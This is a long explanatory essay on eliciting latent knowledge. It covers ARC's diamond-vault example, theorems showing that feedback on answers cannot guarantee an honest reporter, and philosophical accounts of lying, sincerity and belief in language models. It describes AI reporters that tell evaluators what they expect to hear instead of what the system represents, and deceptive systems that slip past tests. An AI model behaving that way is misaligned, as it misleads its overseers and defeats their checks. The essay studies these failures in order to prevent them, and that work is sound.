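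The paper's Theorem 4.1 describes when the two kinds of answer coincide. The agent's observations must settle the question, so that M* gives a single value of Y a probability of 1 once those observations are fixed. The agent must also be capable enough, which Friedl and colleagues measure by its regret δ, the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that, as δ gets smaller, the agent's model gets closer to the true one:

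Pr in Mᴬ (true value of Y | observations) ≥ 1 − (an error at most proportional to δ)

When the error is below one half, the true value is the agent's best guess, so honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof covers almost all environments that meet certain conditions, one of which is that the agent's answer affects only its own reward.

Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when an agent lacks the information to be right every time. If an infallible video review checks every offside decision and the referee earns a reward for each correct one, his best policy is to say what he thinks most likely. But developers cannot check answers this way for the questions that matter in ELK, because they cannot observe the true answers.

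### What the theorems rule out

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. The developers then want it to judge adversarial code, which contains errors too subtle for the engineer to find. The agent could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer's verdict would be. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that predicts the verdict an "evaluation simulator", a term that covers ARC's human simulator as well as agents that simulate a non-human evaluator.

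By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that maximises the training reward in all the training conditions is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

Suppose the agent can recognise a certain bug that the engineer misses 80 per cent of the time. If the agent answers "correct" whenever it finds the bug, it matches the engineer's verdict 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if it answers "incorrect". The highest reward therefore goes to an agent that calls the code correct when its own model implies that it is not. If the engineer's only errors are instead random misclicks on 5 per cent of all snippets, the agent's best guess about the verdict is still its best guess about the truth, so honest answers earn the highest reward.

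Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in conditions outside training. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are equally capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares a goal that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers are best for both goals, so an agent that always tries to agree with the evaluator does perfectly in training. In the code example, this agent gives the right verdict on every training snippet and then approves the adversarial code that the engineer would approve. The strategy does not distinguish between agents that do perfectly in training, so it may produce this one.

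The main step in the proof is showing that the evaluation simulator can perform perfectly in training. The conclusion then follows quickly from the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, its training algorithm could output either. The theorem does not apply if the developers know that the strategy favours the honest agent, whether because of the network's architecture, the learning algorithm or an added penalty. It also doesn't apply if the evaluator is right in every possible condition.

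The paper's abstract states that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty, which is broader than the theorem. An algorithm could take all its feedback from the agent's answers and still have a built-in tendency towards honest agents. If developers could establish that tendency, the theorem would not exclude their strategy.

Because of the words "for all the developers know", the strategy counts as indifferent even if gradient descent would in fact always find the honest agent, as long as nobody has good reason to believe this. The theorem's "may" therefore describes the developers' uncertainty. The theorem shows that perfect performance in training cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show how often training produces a simulator.

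ARC tried to use penalties to make training favour the honest reporter, a kind of strategy that Theorem 5.2 leaves open. ARC's counterexamples show that a penalty can favour the simulator instead, and that which reporter it favours may depend on details of the predictor that developers do not know.

### An agent that shares our variables

Friedl and colleagues assume that M* and Mᴬ contain the same variables and that every question names one of them in a language the agent shares with its developers. If a developer asks about sunshine, the agent has to find and report the most probable value of the sunshine variable in its model, but it doesn't have to work out what "sunshine" corresponds to. Friedl and colleagues therefore study whether an agent reports its best guess and set aside ontology mismatch. They acknowledge this limitation and ask what it would even mean to answer honestly about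 a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model.

The negative result is still relevant to ARC's problem because ARC wants a strategy that works for any predictor's model, including one that happens to share our variables. Feedback on answers is insufficient even in this easier case, where there is no translation problem. If an indifferent strategy cannot guarantee honesty here, it cannot guarantee it in general.

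The positive result is harder to extend to an agent that has no variable for Y. Theorem 4.1 links capability to truthful answers by showing that the agent's probability for each value of Y approaches the true one. Without a variable for Y, somebody first has to say which combination of the agent's variables counts as Y. If this translation is bad, the agent might answer wrongly even with an excellent model of the world. A strategy that solved the problem as the paper defines it would leave this part of ARC's problem unsolved.

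The assumption also removes ARC's reason for doubting the complexity penalty. The translator became complicated because human concepts were complicated functions of the predictor's variables, and with shared variables it only has to look one up. The penalty could still fail, because the evaluator's verdict is also a variable in the paper's diagrams. A capable agent will therefore have a model of the verdict, and looking it up may be just as simple as looking up the truth. The theorems don't establish how hard it is to make training favour honesty, or how much of that difficulty is due to translation.

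### Evidence from inside the model

If two reporters would give the same answers to every question people can check, those answers are not evidence for one over the other. Bayes' rule shows why. The odds on the direct translator, as against the human simulator, change like this when the answers come in:

Odds after = odds before × Pr(answers | translator) / Pr(answers | simulator)

If both reporters were certain to give these answers, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. This is true even after a million correct answers, though those can rule out an incompetent reporter. Confidence that the reporter is honest then has to come from the prior odds, which depend on what the developers know about the biases of their training method, or from evidence other than the answers.

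Tests can still expose some simulators. If the testers know something the labellers don't, they can ask about it and catch a reporter that reproduces what the labellers would think. As with the vault operator, though, a reporter that simulates someone better informed would pass. Christiano and colleagues also suggest training several reporters in different ways and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. This would help if at least one translates directly, but if they are all simulators, they may all approve the same plan.

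The other source of evidence is the model's internal computation. A direct translator and a human simulator compute their answers differently even when the answers are identical, so a researcher who could follow the computations could tell the two apart. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could use methods for inspecting these computations to give feedback in training, alongside experiments on how honest behaviour carries over from easy questions to hard ones.

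Inspecting the network's internals does not automatically solve the problem. If a single neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, a researcher could find it fairly easily, though she would still have to check that it did not track whether a person would *think* the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases where "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's activations. A tool flexible enough to find that function might also be flexible enough to construct what a person would believe and present it as what the network represents. Checking the tool's output against human labels would again fail to distinguish the two, so researchers need another standard for deciding which interpretation is right.

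In 2021, ARC was most excited about an approach that asks why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and both reporters' answers will usually fit that expectation. The translator's answers fit because the predictor's computation links the two moments and the answers reflect that link. The simulator's answers fit because it constructs a story that a person would find coherent. If researchers could trace the reason for the consistency, they might be able to reject the simulator even when its answers are perfect. Christiano and colleagues admitted they had no good account of what a "reason" was.

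They contrasted two ways of showing that a model is consistent. The first, which they called the "just because" explanation, is to run the model on many inputs and check. The second is to point to some structure that explains the result, such as a strong connection between a neuron for the diamond at ten minutes and another for the diamond at eleven. A similar contrast is now central to research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC had described its focus as trying to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability (the study of how networks compute their outputs), but it changed course in 2025. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the new goal, which is to understand a network's outputs better than one could by running it on randomly chosen inputs.

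*Low probability estimation*, a talk on joint work by current and former ARC researchers, covers the conjecture behind that work, the "matching sampling principle". According to this principle, if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a "mechanistic" algorithm, which exploits the network's structure, should be able to estimate it at least as well. This matters for safety because a model might do something catastrophic too rarely for a sample to include it. For the same reason, a reporter that lies only about plans nobody can follow could pass any number of ordinary tests.

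The clearest result so far is for very simple networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates significantly better than those from random sampling. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network made of successive layers, and a wide one has many units in each layer. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any particular input. But these networks have random weights and have not been trained, so they contain no learned knowledge for a reporter to translate. Extending the method to trained networks is a further step.

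The stated aims of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are now broader than answering questions about a vault. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes the plan as finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect and correct misalignment. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which sets out the agenda as of 2026, treats how often a model will cause a catastrophe as a quantity to estimate. ARC hopes to build an estimator that holds up under adversarial pressure, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The agenda also includes an optional tool, called mechanistic anomaly detection, for telling whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons", which is what the vault's owner would want to know about the picture of her diamond.

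## What sincere assertion requires, and whether a reporter meets it

Suppose researchers looked inside a reporter and found a human simulator. The vault's owner might complain that the reporter had lied to her. Whether she would be right depends on what lying involves and on who or what made the statements.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition of lying has four conditions. The liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

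A statement needs conventional signs, such as words, Morse code or a nod. Someone who fakes a limp may fool people, but she has not lied, because she has not stated anything. On the traditional definition, a lie can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. The prisoner thinks the man is with his cousins, so he lies and says "in the cemetery", which is where the comrade turns out to be.

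The intention to deceive is the most disputed condition. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated on an exam and tells the dean that he did not. The student doesn't expect or want the dean to believe him, but denies it because the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson counts this as a lie because the student says something false in a context where, by saying it, he guarantees that it is true. This warranty replaces the intention to deceive in Carson's definition. Andreas Stokke instead requires an assertion, which he defines as saying something and so proposing that everyone in the conversation accept it. Both replacements have critics. If the dean already knows what happened, for example, it is unclear how the student could guarantee the opposite to him.

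Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed, and it doesn't require a false statement. In one of the entry's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before, so she misleads John without lying to him.

Withholding information leaves the other person ignorant rather than mistaken. If I hide part of the newspaper so that you won't read about an earthquake, you don't form a false belief about the earthquake, and philosophers disagree about whether I have deceived you. But silence can amount to a statement if people have agreed what it means. In a California case, a prospective juror stayed silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty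 of perjury.

Suppose that in the vault, a photo of the diamond covers the camera lens, the pedestal is empty, and the predictor represents both facts. The owner asks whether the diamond is still there. A speaker who knew what the predictor represents could lie to her by answering "yes". It could mislead her by truthfully answering that the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal. Or it could withhold the information by declining to answer.

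### Sincerity and accuracy

The definitions of lying concern what a speaker does with a belief, not how good the belief is. Bernard Williams's 2002 book on truthfulness reflects this difference by distinguishing two virtues, accuracy and sincerity. According to a review of the book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truth and Truthfulness*, accuracy means investigating the evidence carefully before accepting a belief, and sincerity means genuinely expressing to others what one believes. Williams gives each virtue its own chapter and discusses lying under sincerity.

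At first sight, ELK divides these virtues between the two parts of the system. Accuracy depends on the predictor, which has to work out what is going on in the room, and something like sincerity depends on the reporter. If a thief fools the predictor, the direct translator repeats the mistake, as a sincere speaker would. The simulator, by contrast, ignores accurate information that the system already has.

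This division leaves out a step, because a reporter has to find out what the predictor represents before it can pass that on. People do the equivalent so effortlessly that they rarely notice it. Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, quotes Williams's remark that sincerity doesn't typically require any special accuracy in discovering what one believes. In the simplest case, I come across my belief as what I would spontaneously say. But a trained network's spontaneous output isn't guaranteed to match what the network represents, and may instead be what a person would have concluded. ARC does not know how to train a reporter to find out what the predictor represents.

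Moran argues that sincerity does not cover this step even in people. On his account, a speaker is sincere if he says what he *takes himself* to believe, and he may be wrong about that. Suppose a man has a repressed belief that he is a coward, but takes himself to believe that he is brave. He is sincere if he says that he is brave, and insincere if he says for some private reason that he is a coward, even though he actually believes it. This kind of sincerity would be too weak for the vault, because a system could sincerely report everything it took itself to believe and still leave out the photo over the lens.

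Moran also thinks that sincere speech offers something that access to a person's beliefs does not. He starts from a passage in which the ancient philosopher Plotinus imagines souls that have left their bodies and don't need speech, because each can see directly what is in the others. Moran rejects the picture this suggests, that sincere speech is a second-best substitute for looking into someone's mind. When I tell you something, I take responsibility for your believing it, and you can ask me to clarify or justify what I said. If you merely infer a belief from my behaviour, you have to work out for yourself what it means and whether to rely on it. Moran borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the expression a person "gives" and the expression he "gives off".

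A neuron that tracks the diamond would give off information. The owner might find it harder to interpret than an answer in English, but if she could read it reliably, she would learn what she wants to know. ARC requires the system to give good answers, but not to take responsibility for them. In this respect ELK is closer to Plotinus's picture than to Moran's. Moran's point still has some practical force, since an owner who can ask follow-up questions is better placed than one looking at a single number.

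### Applying the conditions to the two reporters

Both reporters produce sentences in ordinary language, and the owner takes them in their ordinary meaning, but that may not be enough to make them statements. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan give a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as commonly accepted. It requires a speaker to believe that her words have a standard use and to intend her hearer to recognise that she is using them that way. A system that can predict how people use words may have something like the belief, but ARC's description of the reporters gives no reason to attribute the intention to either of them. A sign on a door has no intentions either, but somebody put it there to tell people something. The reporter's developers are in a similar position, except that they don't know what sentences it will produce.

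The belief condition separates the two reporters if the predictor's state counts as a belief and that belief is the speaker's own. The translator's "no" then matches the belief, and the simulator's "yes" contradicts it. But if the speaker is the reporter alone, the simulator has no belief about the diamond for its answer to contradict, only a calculation of what a person would think.

The addressee is a person in both cases, so that condition is met, but the simulator does not meet the intention condition. Its calculation never includes the effect of its answer on the owner. A liar usually changes his story once he learns that his victim has seen through it. The simulator would give the same answer even if the owner had already walked into the vault and found the pedestal empty, because it simulates a person who has only the plan and the video. The simulator is therefore not lying on the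 traditional definition.

The system as a whole looks more suspicious than the reporter alone, because a search procedure chooses plans partly by how the reporter answers questions about them. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator would bring back the incentive to tamper with the sensors whenever tampering could fool the owner. The search would favour the photo plan because it leads to a reassuring video and a reassuring answer. If any part of the system resembles an intention to deceive, it is this selection of the plan. The simulator is closer to a tool used in the deception, like the photo, than to the thief who puts the photo up.

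The simulator is harder to excuse under definitions that don't require an intention to deceive. The owner installed the reporter so that she could rely on its answers, so those answers seem to carry a warranty. But the developers may be the ones giving the warranty, in which case they have guaranteed something they could not check. On Stokke's account, the question is whether the simulator proposes that the owner accept its answer. She will treat the answer as settled when she approves the plan, but that doesn't show that the simulator proposed anything.

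Under Williams's conditions on assertion, which Moran quotes, a speaker who asserts something must utter a sentence with that meaning, and must either express his belief in it or intend the listener to think that he believes it. The simulator does neither when it answers "yes", so it hasn't made an assertion, even an insincere one. The direct translator does express the system's belief, if the system has one, so it would be the only one of the two reporters to assert anything.

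Moran thinks these conditions are too narrow, and his counterexample fits the simulator well. In an exam, a teacher asks a student to describe the chief causes of the American Civil War. The lectures played down slavery, and the student isn't convinced by their explanation, but he reproduces it competently. Moran sees no reason to deny that the student is making assertions. They are insincere, yet he isn't trying to mislead the teacher about the war or about his own opinions. The simulator likewise gives the answer its graders would mark as correct. The important difference is that the teacher knows the exam tests what the student learned from the lectures, whereas the owner thinks she is finding out about her diamond.

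The direct translator does not meet every condition for sincere assertion either. Moran holds that a speaker can give his word only if he is conscious of what he is doing, and the Bayes-net description of a translator does not require it to be conscious of anything. By that standard, even a perfect translator would not be *telling* the owner that the diamond is gone.

### "A person would think …"

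The predictor has correctly computed that the pedestal is empty, and the simulator may also have correctly computed what a person would conclude, so it would be misleading to call the simulator mistaken. Its answer is false because the owner asked what happened to the diamond, and the simulator gave her what somebody in her position would think had happened.

Suppose the reporter made this explicit by answering, when the photo covers the lens, "A person who saw this plan and this video would think that the diamond is safe." That answer is true, and the system has good reason to "believe" it. The reporter would no longer meet the belief condition for lying, so an evaluator would have to look for something other than a lie.

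The phrase might still mislead the owner. If she hears it only once, she will probably assume that the reporter has nothing better to offer, just as John assumed that Mary had no recent meeting to report. Some philosophers count a deliberately false implication of this kind as a lie, although the traditional definition does not. If the reporter prefaces every answer with the phrase and the owner knows why, there is no false implication, because she knows that the answer is an estimate of human opinion and that the system may have information that would overturn it.

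The prefaced simulator would be honest on that understanding, but it would not solve ELK, because the owner asked whether the diamond was there and the system had a better answer than the one it gave. She would learn roughly what she could have worked out by carefully studying the plan and the video herself. The preface would at least stop her from giving the answer more weight than that.

Developers also could not safely add the preface without knowing which reporter they had. If it were a direct translator, the preface would change a true answer, that the diamond was gone, into a false one, that a person would think it was gone. The second answer is false because the photo would fool everyone.

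Training the reporter on two separate questions, "What would a person think?" and "What happened?", would not help either. The two questions have the same answer whenever the labelers are right, so both reporters would still fit the labels equally well.

### One speaker

How bad the simulator's answer looks depends on whether the predictor and reporter are one speaker. ARC's report offers good support for thinking they are. In the formal problem statement, a single modified model both does the original job and answers the questions, and ARC's condition about what the system "knows" applies to that model as a whole.

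Christiano and colleagues use the same vocabulary when they explain how to show that a training method has failed. A critic has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. They consider this last point most likely when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event "while simultaneously claiming that the event did not occur", a description that attributes both the prediction and the claim to the same model.

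They write that if large language models become less comprehensible as they improve, it will be increasingly unclear whether the models are using words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say. They again describe the difference between the two reporters as a difference in how one speaker uses language.

On this reading, the simulator gives an answer that the speaker knows to be false, though this need not involve any scheming. Suppose a guide knows a bridge is unsafe but tells walkers it is fine, because that is what they would conclude from looking at it. He is not being sincere, and definitions of lying that require only an untruthful assertion would count his answer as a lie.

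The obvious objection is that the knowledge and the answer come from different places. Suppose a company's engineers have found a fault in a product, but its press office, working from the published brochure, tells customers there is none. People would naturally say the company lied, especially if the press office had access to the engineers' findings and didn't look. The simulator also has access to the predictor's information and doesn't use it. But the company's case has an innocent explanation, that nobody in the press office believed the statement was false, and the same explanation may hold for the simulator.

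A single speaker also becomes harder to identify as the predictor becomes more complicated. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that trains a small special-purpose model while forecasting, perhaps to simulate how the objects in the room interact. This inner model may contain latent knowledge of its own, and an outer reporter would need an "inner reporter" to translate it. They expect a realistic AI to contain many such models in a "complicated and fuzzy mess". If only one inner model represents the theft, it is not clear that the system as a whole knew about it.

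### An instrument, or an interpreter

Much of the same report treats the reporter as a device for reading the predictor. In ARC's pseudocode, the reporter is a function with its own parameters. It takes a question and a vector describing the predictor's internal state, and returns an answer. Developers could even train a reporter to answer only one question. If a network had a thousand such reporters as output heads, we would not naturally count them as a thousand sincere speakers.

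Christiano and colleagues compare the translator to a dictionary. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, the translator might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor's net are equal. This works only if those nodes represent what the translator takes them to represent. If they represent something else in another predictor, the same translator will give gibberish answers there.

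The human simulator, by contrast, needs only the nodes that represent the video, so it would still give plausible answers with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. ARC considers using this in training, by penalising a reporter according to the number of different predictors it works well with. The proposal treats the reporter as something that can be detached from one predictor and tried on another.

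ARC's counterexample is a simulator that has memorised what its own predictor looks like. It answers as a person would when attached to that predictor and gives nonsense when attached to any other, so it works with exactly one predictor and avoids the penalty. Memorising the predictor can require little information if the predictor is simple to describe, as it might be if it modelled a huge number of atoms that all obeyed the same few laws. So a reporter can be sensitive to its source without being faithful to it, because faithfulness also requires that its answers get their content from what the source represents.

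People want an interpreter to be faithful to the source. If a witness lies in Italian and a court interpreter translates the lie into English, only the witness has lied. But if the interpreter misses a sentence and fills the gap with what witnesses usually say, she misleads the court, because everyone in the room takes her to be vouching for the translation. The simulator makes this kind of substitution in every answer. An interpreter would know she was doing it, but the simulator need not represent whether its answers are faithful. It may be closer to a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, which is right in most living rooms but would be wrong in a fire.

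ARC's problem statement does not settle which reading is right, because it allows developers either to train the modified model as a whole with a new loss or to train the predictor first and add the ability to answer questions afterwards. Joint training would blur the boundary between the predictor and the reporter. The predictor already has to model people to forecast what they do on camera, and Christiano and colleagues think a jointly trained reporter would almost inevitably reuse some of that machinery.

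Whether we think of the reporter as a speaker or an instrument affects what evidence would justify trusting it. If someone has been honest with me about money and her health, I have some reason to believe her about her work, because I think of honesty as one of her traits. A thermometer's accuracy at room temperature gives me no such reason to trust it in a furnace. I need to know how it works, or how it has performed at high temperatures. So an owner who thinks of her reporter as a speaker may take its record on easy questions as evidence of its character. If she thinks of it as an instrument, she will ask what ties its answers to the predictor when nobody can check them.

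The instrument reading fits ARC's success condition better. The condition compares an answer with what the model "knows" and does not mention intentions, warranties or responsibility, so a device with no more inner life than a thermometer could satisfy it. Christiano and colleagues also list defining "honesty" among the problems they are *not* engaging with. The speaker reading adds the requirement to answer the question the owner actually asked, in her sense of the words, rather than an easier related question.

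### Definitions without intention

A defender of the word "honest" can reply that the philosophical conditions are stricter than anyone needs. In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals, Evans defines honesty, for an AI system that understands language, as asserting only what it believes. This definition doesn't mention what the system is trying to do to its listener, and the formal definition by Friedl and colleagues also leaves out intention.

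If the vault's system as a whole counts as believing that the diamond is gone, Evans's definition makes the simulator's "yes" dishonest, whether or not the simulator wanted to fool anyone. One of his examples is a system that believes the Earth is flat but asserts that it is round to do better on science quizzes. That system is truthful but not honest. In the photo case, the simulator also gives the answer its graders will accept, but the graders are wrong, so its answer is neither truthful nor honest.

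Evans states the definition in two ways that are not quite equivalent. In his summary, honest systems "accurately report what they believe", while in the main definition they assert only what they believe. A system that never says anything meets the main definition but does not accurately report its beliefs. Similarly, Moran's repressed coward is sincere when he calls himself brave, but he does not accurately report what he believes. ELK requires accurate reporting, as in Evans's summary.

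Evans deals with silence through a further property, candour. He notes that an honest system is most useful if it is also knowledgeable and candid, meaning "willing and able to answer questions". He treats candour as a desirable addition to honesty, whereas ARC's success condition already requires it.

Some definitions of lying require neither belief nor words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites one by Smith, which counts any behaviour as lying if its function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. On this definition, a bird that drags a healthy wing to lure a fox away from its nest is lying.

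Whether the simulator lies in this sense depends on what its answers are for. Suppose their function is whatever training selected them to do. If a trick fooled the labellers during training, then training rewarded false answers about it, and giving false information became part of the simulator's function. If every label was correct, training never rewarded a falsehood. The simulator's false answers about harder plans would then be a side effect of a method that had worked well before. They would not be lies under Smith's definition, even though the owner hears the same "yes" and loses the diamond in both cases.

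This suggests that she can judge an individual answer without considering intention, though she may still need to consider it to predict the next one. A simulator gives false answers wherever a person would be wrong, even on trivial matters such as which of two identical screws came loose. A system that set out to deceive her would give false answers where they served its purposes, and might answer trivial questions accurately. Testing the reporter on trivial questions that people tend to get wrong could therefore expose a simulator but fail to detect a deceptive system.

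Removing intention also makes the definition depend more on its remaining terms, including belief. Evans admits that it can be unclear what it means for a language model to believe a statement. If the predictor's state is not a belief, his definition can't be used to judge the simulator, although the owner can still ask whether the answer was faithful to that state.

### Where the properties come apart

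Not lying, candour and legibility often go together in people we trust, but a system can have any of them without the others. The hardest case for the owner is a sincere speaker that cannot report what it knows. Imagine a network in which one part represents the photo over the lens, but the part that produces answers never receives this information. The network answers every question as fully as it can, and says the diamond is safe. It is in much the same position as Moran's man with the repressed belief. Training it to be more sincere or more forthcoming would not help the owner, because the information still would not reach the part that produces answers. She needs a better connection between the two parts, or some other way to read the part that represents the photo.

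In each row of the table, the photo covers the lens, the pedestal is empty, and something inside the system represents both facts. The owner asks whether the diamond is still there. Except where noted, nobody can read the system's internal state.

| Case | Does it lie? | Is it candid? | Is it legible? | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere speaker stays silent | No | No | No | Nothing about the diamond, unless they have agreed what silence means |
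| A speaker answers, "The camera shows a diamond on the pedestal" | No | No | No | What is on the screen, from which she will probably infer that the diamond is safe |
| A simulator answers, "A person would think it is safe" | No | No | No | Roughly what she could have concluded from the plan and the video |
| A liar says "yes", but researchers can read its activations | Yes | No | Yes | That the diamond has gone and that the speaker is lying, if she checks the activations |
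| A readable model never speaks | No | No | Yes | That the diamond has gone, if somebody knows where to look and how to interpret it |
| A sincere speaker's answers cannot reach what the system knows | No | Yes | No | That the speaker sincerely takes the diamond to be safe, which is no help |
| A direct translator says "no" | No | Yes | Yes, on questions people can ask | That the diamond has gone, though not necessarily how |

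## Whether latent knowledge counts as belief

An answer is dishonest only if it contradicts something the speaker believes. The predictor's forecast depends on the photo over the lens, but it is harder to say whether anything in the system believes the photo is there. If nothing does, the human simulator's "yes" is false but not dishonest.

### ARC's test for knowledge

Christiano and colleagues ask whether some feature of a model's computation tracks a fact, and whether tracking that fact improves the model's performance. They use these questions in place of a formal definition of knowledge.

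The word "because" excludes facts that could be worked out from the predictor's activations but don't help its forecast. Suppose an expert could tell which factory made the diamond's pedestal from its serial number. The predictor probably represents the digits, since they will be visible in the next frame too, so anyone who knew the numbering system could work out the factory from its activations. But the digits help the forecast only because of how they look, so the predictor doesn't count as knowing about the factory. It does count as knowing about the photo, because its forecast would be wrong if it didn't represent the photo.

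In other respects the test is easy to pass. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature, and the thermostat depends on that bending to work. A system can pass without being able to put the information into words or draw any other conclusion from it.

The term "latent knowledge" might even apply to information that never enters a system's main reasoning. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that uses the equivalent of pen and paper to run algorithms it expects to improve its forecasts. These algorithms may build up latent knowledge of their own. Similarly, a clerk might follow the instructions on a long form and enter a figure in the last box that shows the company is insolvent. She has done her job well because the figure is right, but she has no opinion about the company's finances. If a shareholder asks and she says she knows of no problem, she is sincere.

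### Contents and dispositions

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to believe something. On representational views, a person who believes that it is raining has an internal state with that content, which combines with her other beliefs to produce conclusions and with her desires to produce actions. On dispositional views, the belief consists in what she would do, say and infer, regardless of how her brain makes this happen. For example, she would take an umbrella and be surprised to see a dry pavement.

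Dispositional views easily account for beliefs that people have never consciously considered. Most people believe that their dentist is shorter than a lighthouse, though few have ever had the thought. A predictor with a node for every point in space has no node for "the diamond is in the vault", but it may believe this in the same way, because it follows so readily from what the predictor does represent. This is less plausible the harder the conclusion is to derive. People who accept the axioms of geometry don't thereby believe every theorem. Similarly, if the translation into human concepts is extremely complicated, the predictor may not believe that the diamond is missing, even when this follows from what it represents.

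Friedl and colleagues use "knowledge" in its everyday sense, noting that philosophers have no agreed theory of it. They define an agent by the policy it would adopt in each possible set of conditions, which resembles a dispositional view. In one of their examples, an AI weather reporter learns that a wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If its reward depends on the actual weather, a capable reporter stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements.

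One could test the predictor in a similar way, by changing the plan so that the tape fails and the photo falls off the lens. If the forecast then changes to show an empty pedestal, the predictor was tracking both the photo and the diamond. But a system with a human simulator attached has conflicting dispositions, since it forecasts video as if a photo covered the lens and answers questions as if the lens were uncovered. A dispositional view therefore doesn't clearly settle what such a system believes.

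### States cut off from reasoning

In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that the mind contains many states that carry information and help to produce beliefs without being beliefs. He called these states subdoxastic. People normally have conscious access to their beliefs and can report them, but they cannot report their subdoxastic states. Beliefs also combine freely with one another in inference, while subdoxastic states are largely isolated from such inference.

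For example, English speakers can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, and on many theories they can do this because their minds store grammatical rules. Suppose a linguist holds that no rule of any language has a certain property, but one of the rules stored in her own head has it. If she *believed* that rule, she could conclude that her theory was false. But because the rule is merely stored, she has to discover it from evidence like everybody else.

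The predictor's information about the photo fails Stich's test of report, since the predictor can't produce reports until somebody adds a reporter. That alone shows little, because a person who loses the ability to speak doesn't lose her beliefs. The test of inference is more revealing. In ARC's Bayes net, the node for the photo is connected to others, and changing its probability changes the predictor's other estimates about the room, so the information behaves much like a belief within the net. A real network might use a trace of the photo only to get certain pixels right, which would be closer to the linguist's stored rule.

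### Standards for language models

Some critics argue that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that these critics confuse what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Natural selection rewarded people for passing on their genes, and as a by-product people came to track the truth, at least in some areas.

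The usual ways of finding out what somebody believes do not transfer well to a language model. For example, one can pay a person for her forecasts. If she announces a probability x, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If she thinks the probability is 0.7, she expects to earn 79 cents by announcing 0.7 and only 70 cents by announcing certainty, so she earns more by being honest. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model can't receive the money and might not want it. In the vault, the owner would also have no way to settle the bet.

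They also considered a language model's behaviour too limited to reveal its beliefs. That was a fairer description in 2024 than it is now, when developers use these models as agents that edit code over many steps. Their other reason for looking inside the model still holds, because researchers can inspect and alter every number in a network. They look for a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a degree of confidence, and then uses that to decide what to output. They set four requirements for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which is a matter of degree.

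*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about things the model ought to know. Herrmann and Levinstein want true beliefs to explain the model's success, so they reject the more forgiving standard of being reasonable given the training data. They compare the accuracy requirement to interpreting a stranger's language, where one starts by assuming that she is right about whether there are chairs in the room but assumes nothing about her views on monetary policy.

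*Coherence* means that the representation follows the rules of logic and probability. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't, and rewording a sentence should not change how strongly the model believes it. The representation should also cover combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to one.

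*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. They allow that a model might track the truth in a piecemeal way, and so have beliefs in some sense, without having a single representation of truth that researchers could find and read. Uniformity is therefore partly about whether researchers can read a model's beliefs. Similarly, a person's beliefs would be just as real if neuroscientists needed a different scanner for each topic.

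*Use* means that the model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief. In one of their illustrations, a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain picks the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. The test is harder to run in general because nobody knows what else the model's output depends on. True beliefs are also as useful to a deceiver as to an honest speaker.

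Accuracy and coherence don't distinguish the truth from what people think is true. Herrmann and Levinstein note that any usable test set must consist of settled facts, and for those facts "true" coincides with "believed by most Westerners". Popular opinion can be fairly coherent too. The same overlap helps the human simulator.

ARC's test for knowledge is roughly whether a representation is accurate and whether the system uses it. ARC's imaginary Bayes net would also score well on coherence, because it is a probability distribution. But the use criterion becomes ambiguous once a human simulator is attached, because the forecast and the answers then rely on different representations. Someone who looked only at the answers might conclude that the simulator's estimate of human opinion was the system's belief.

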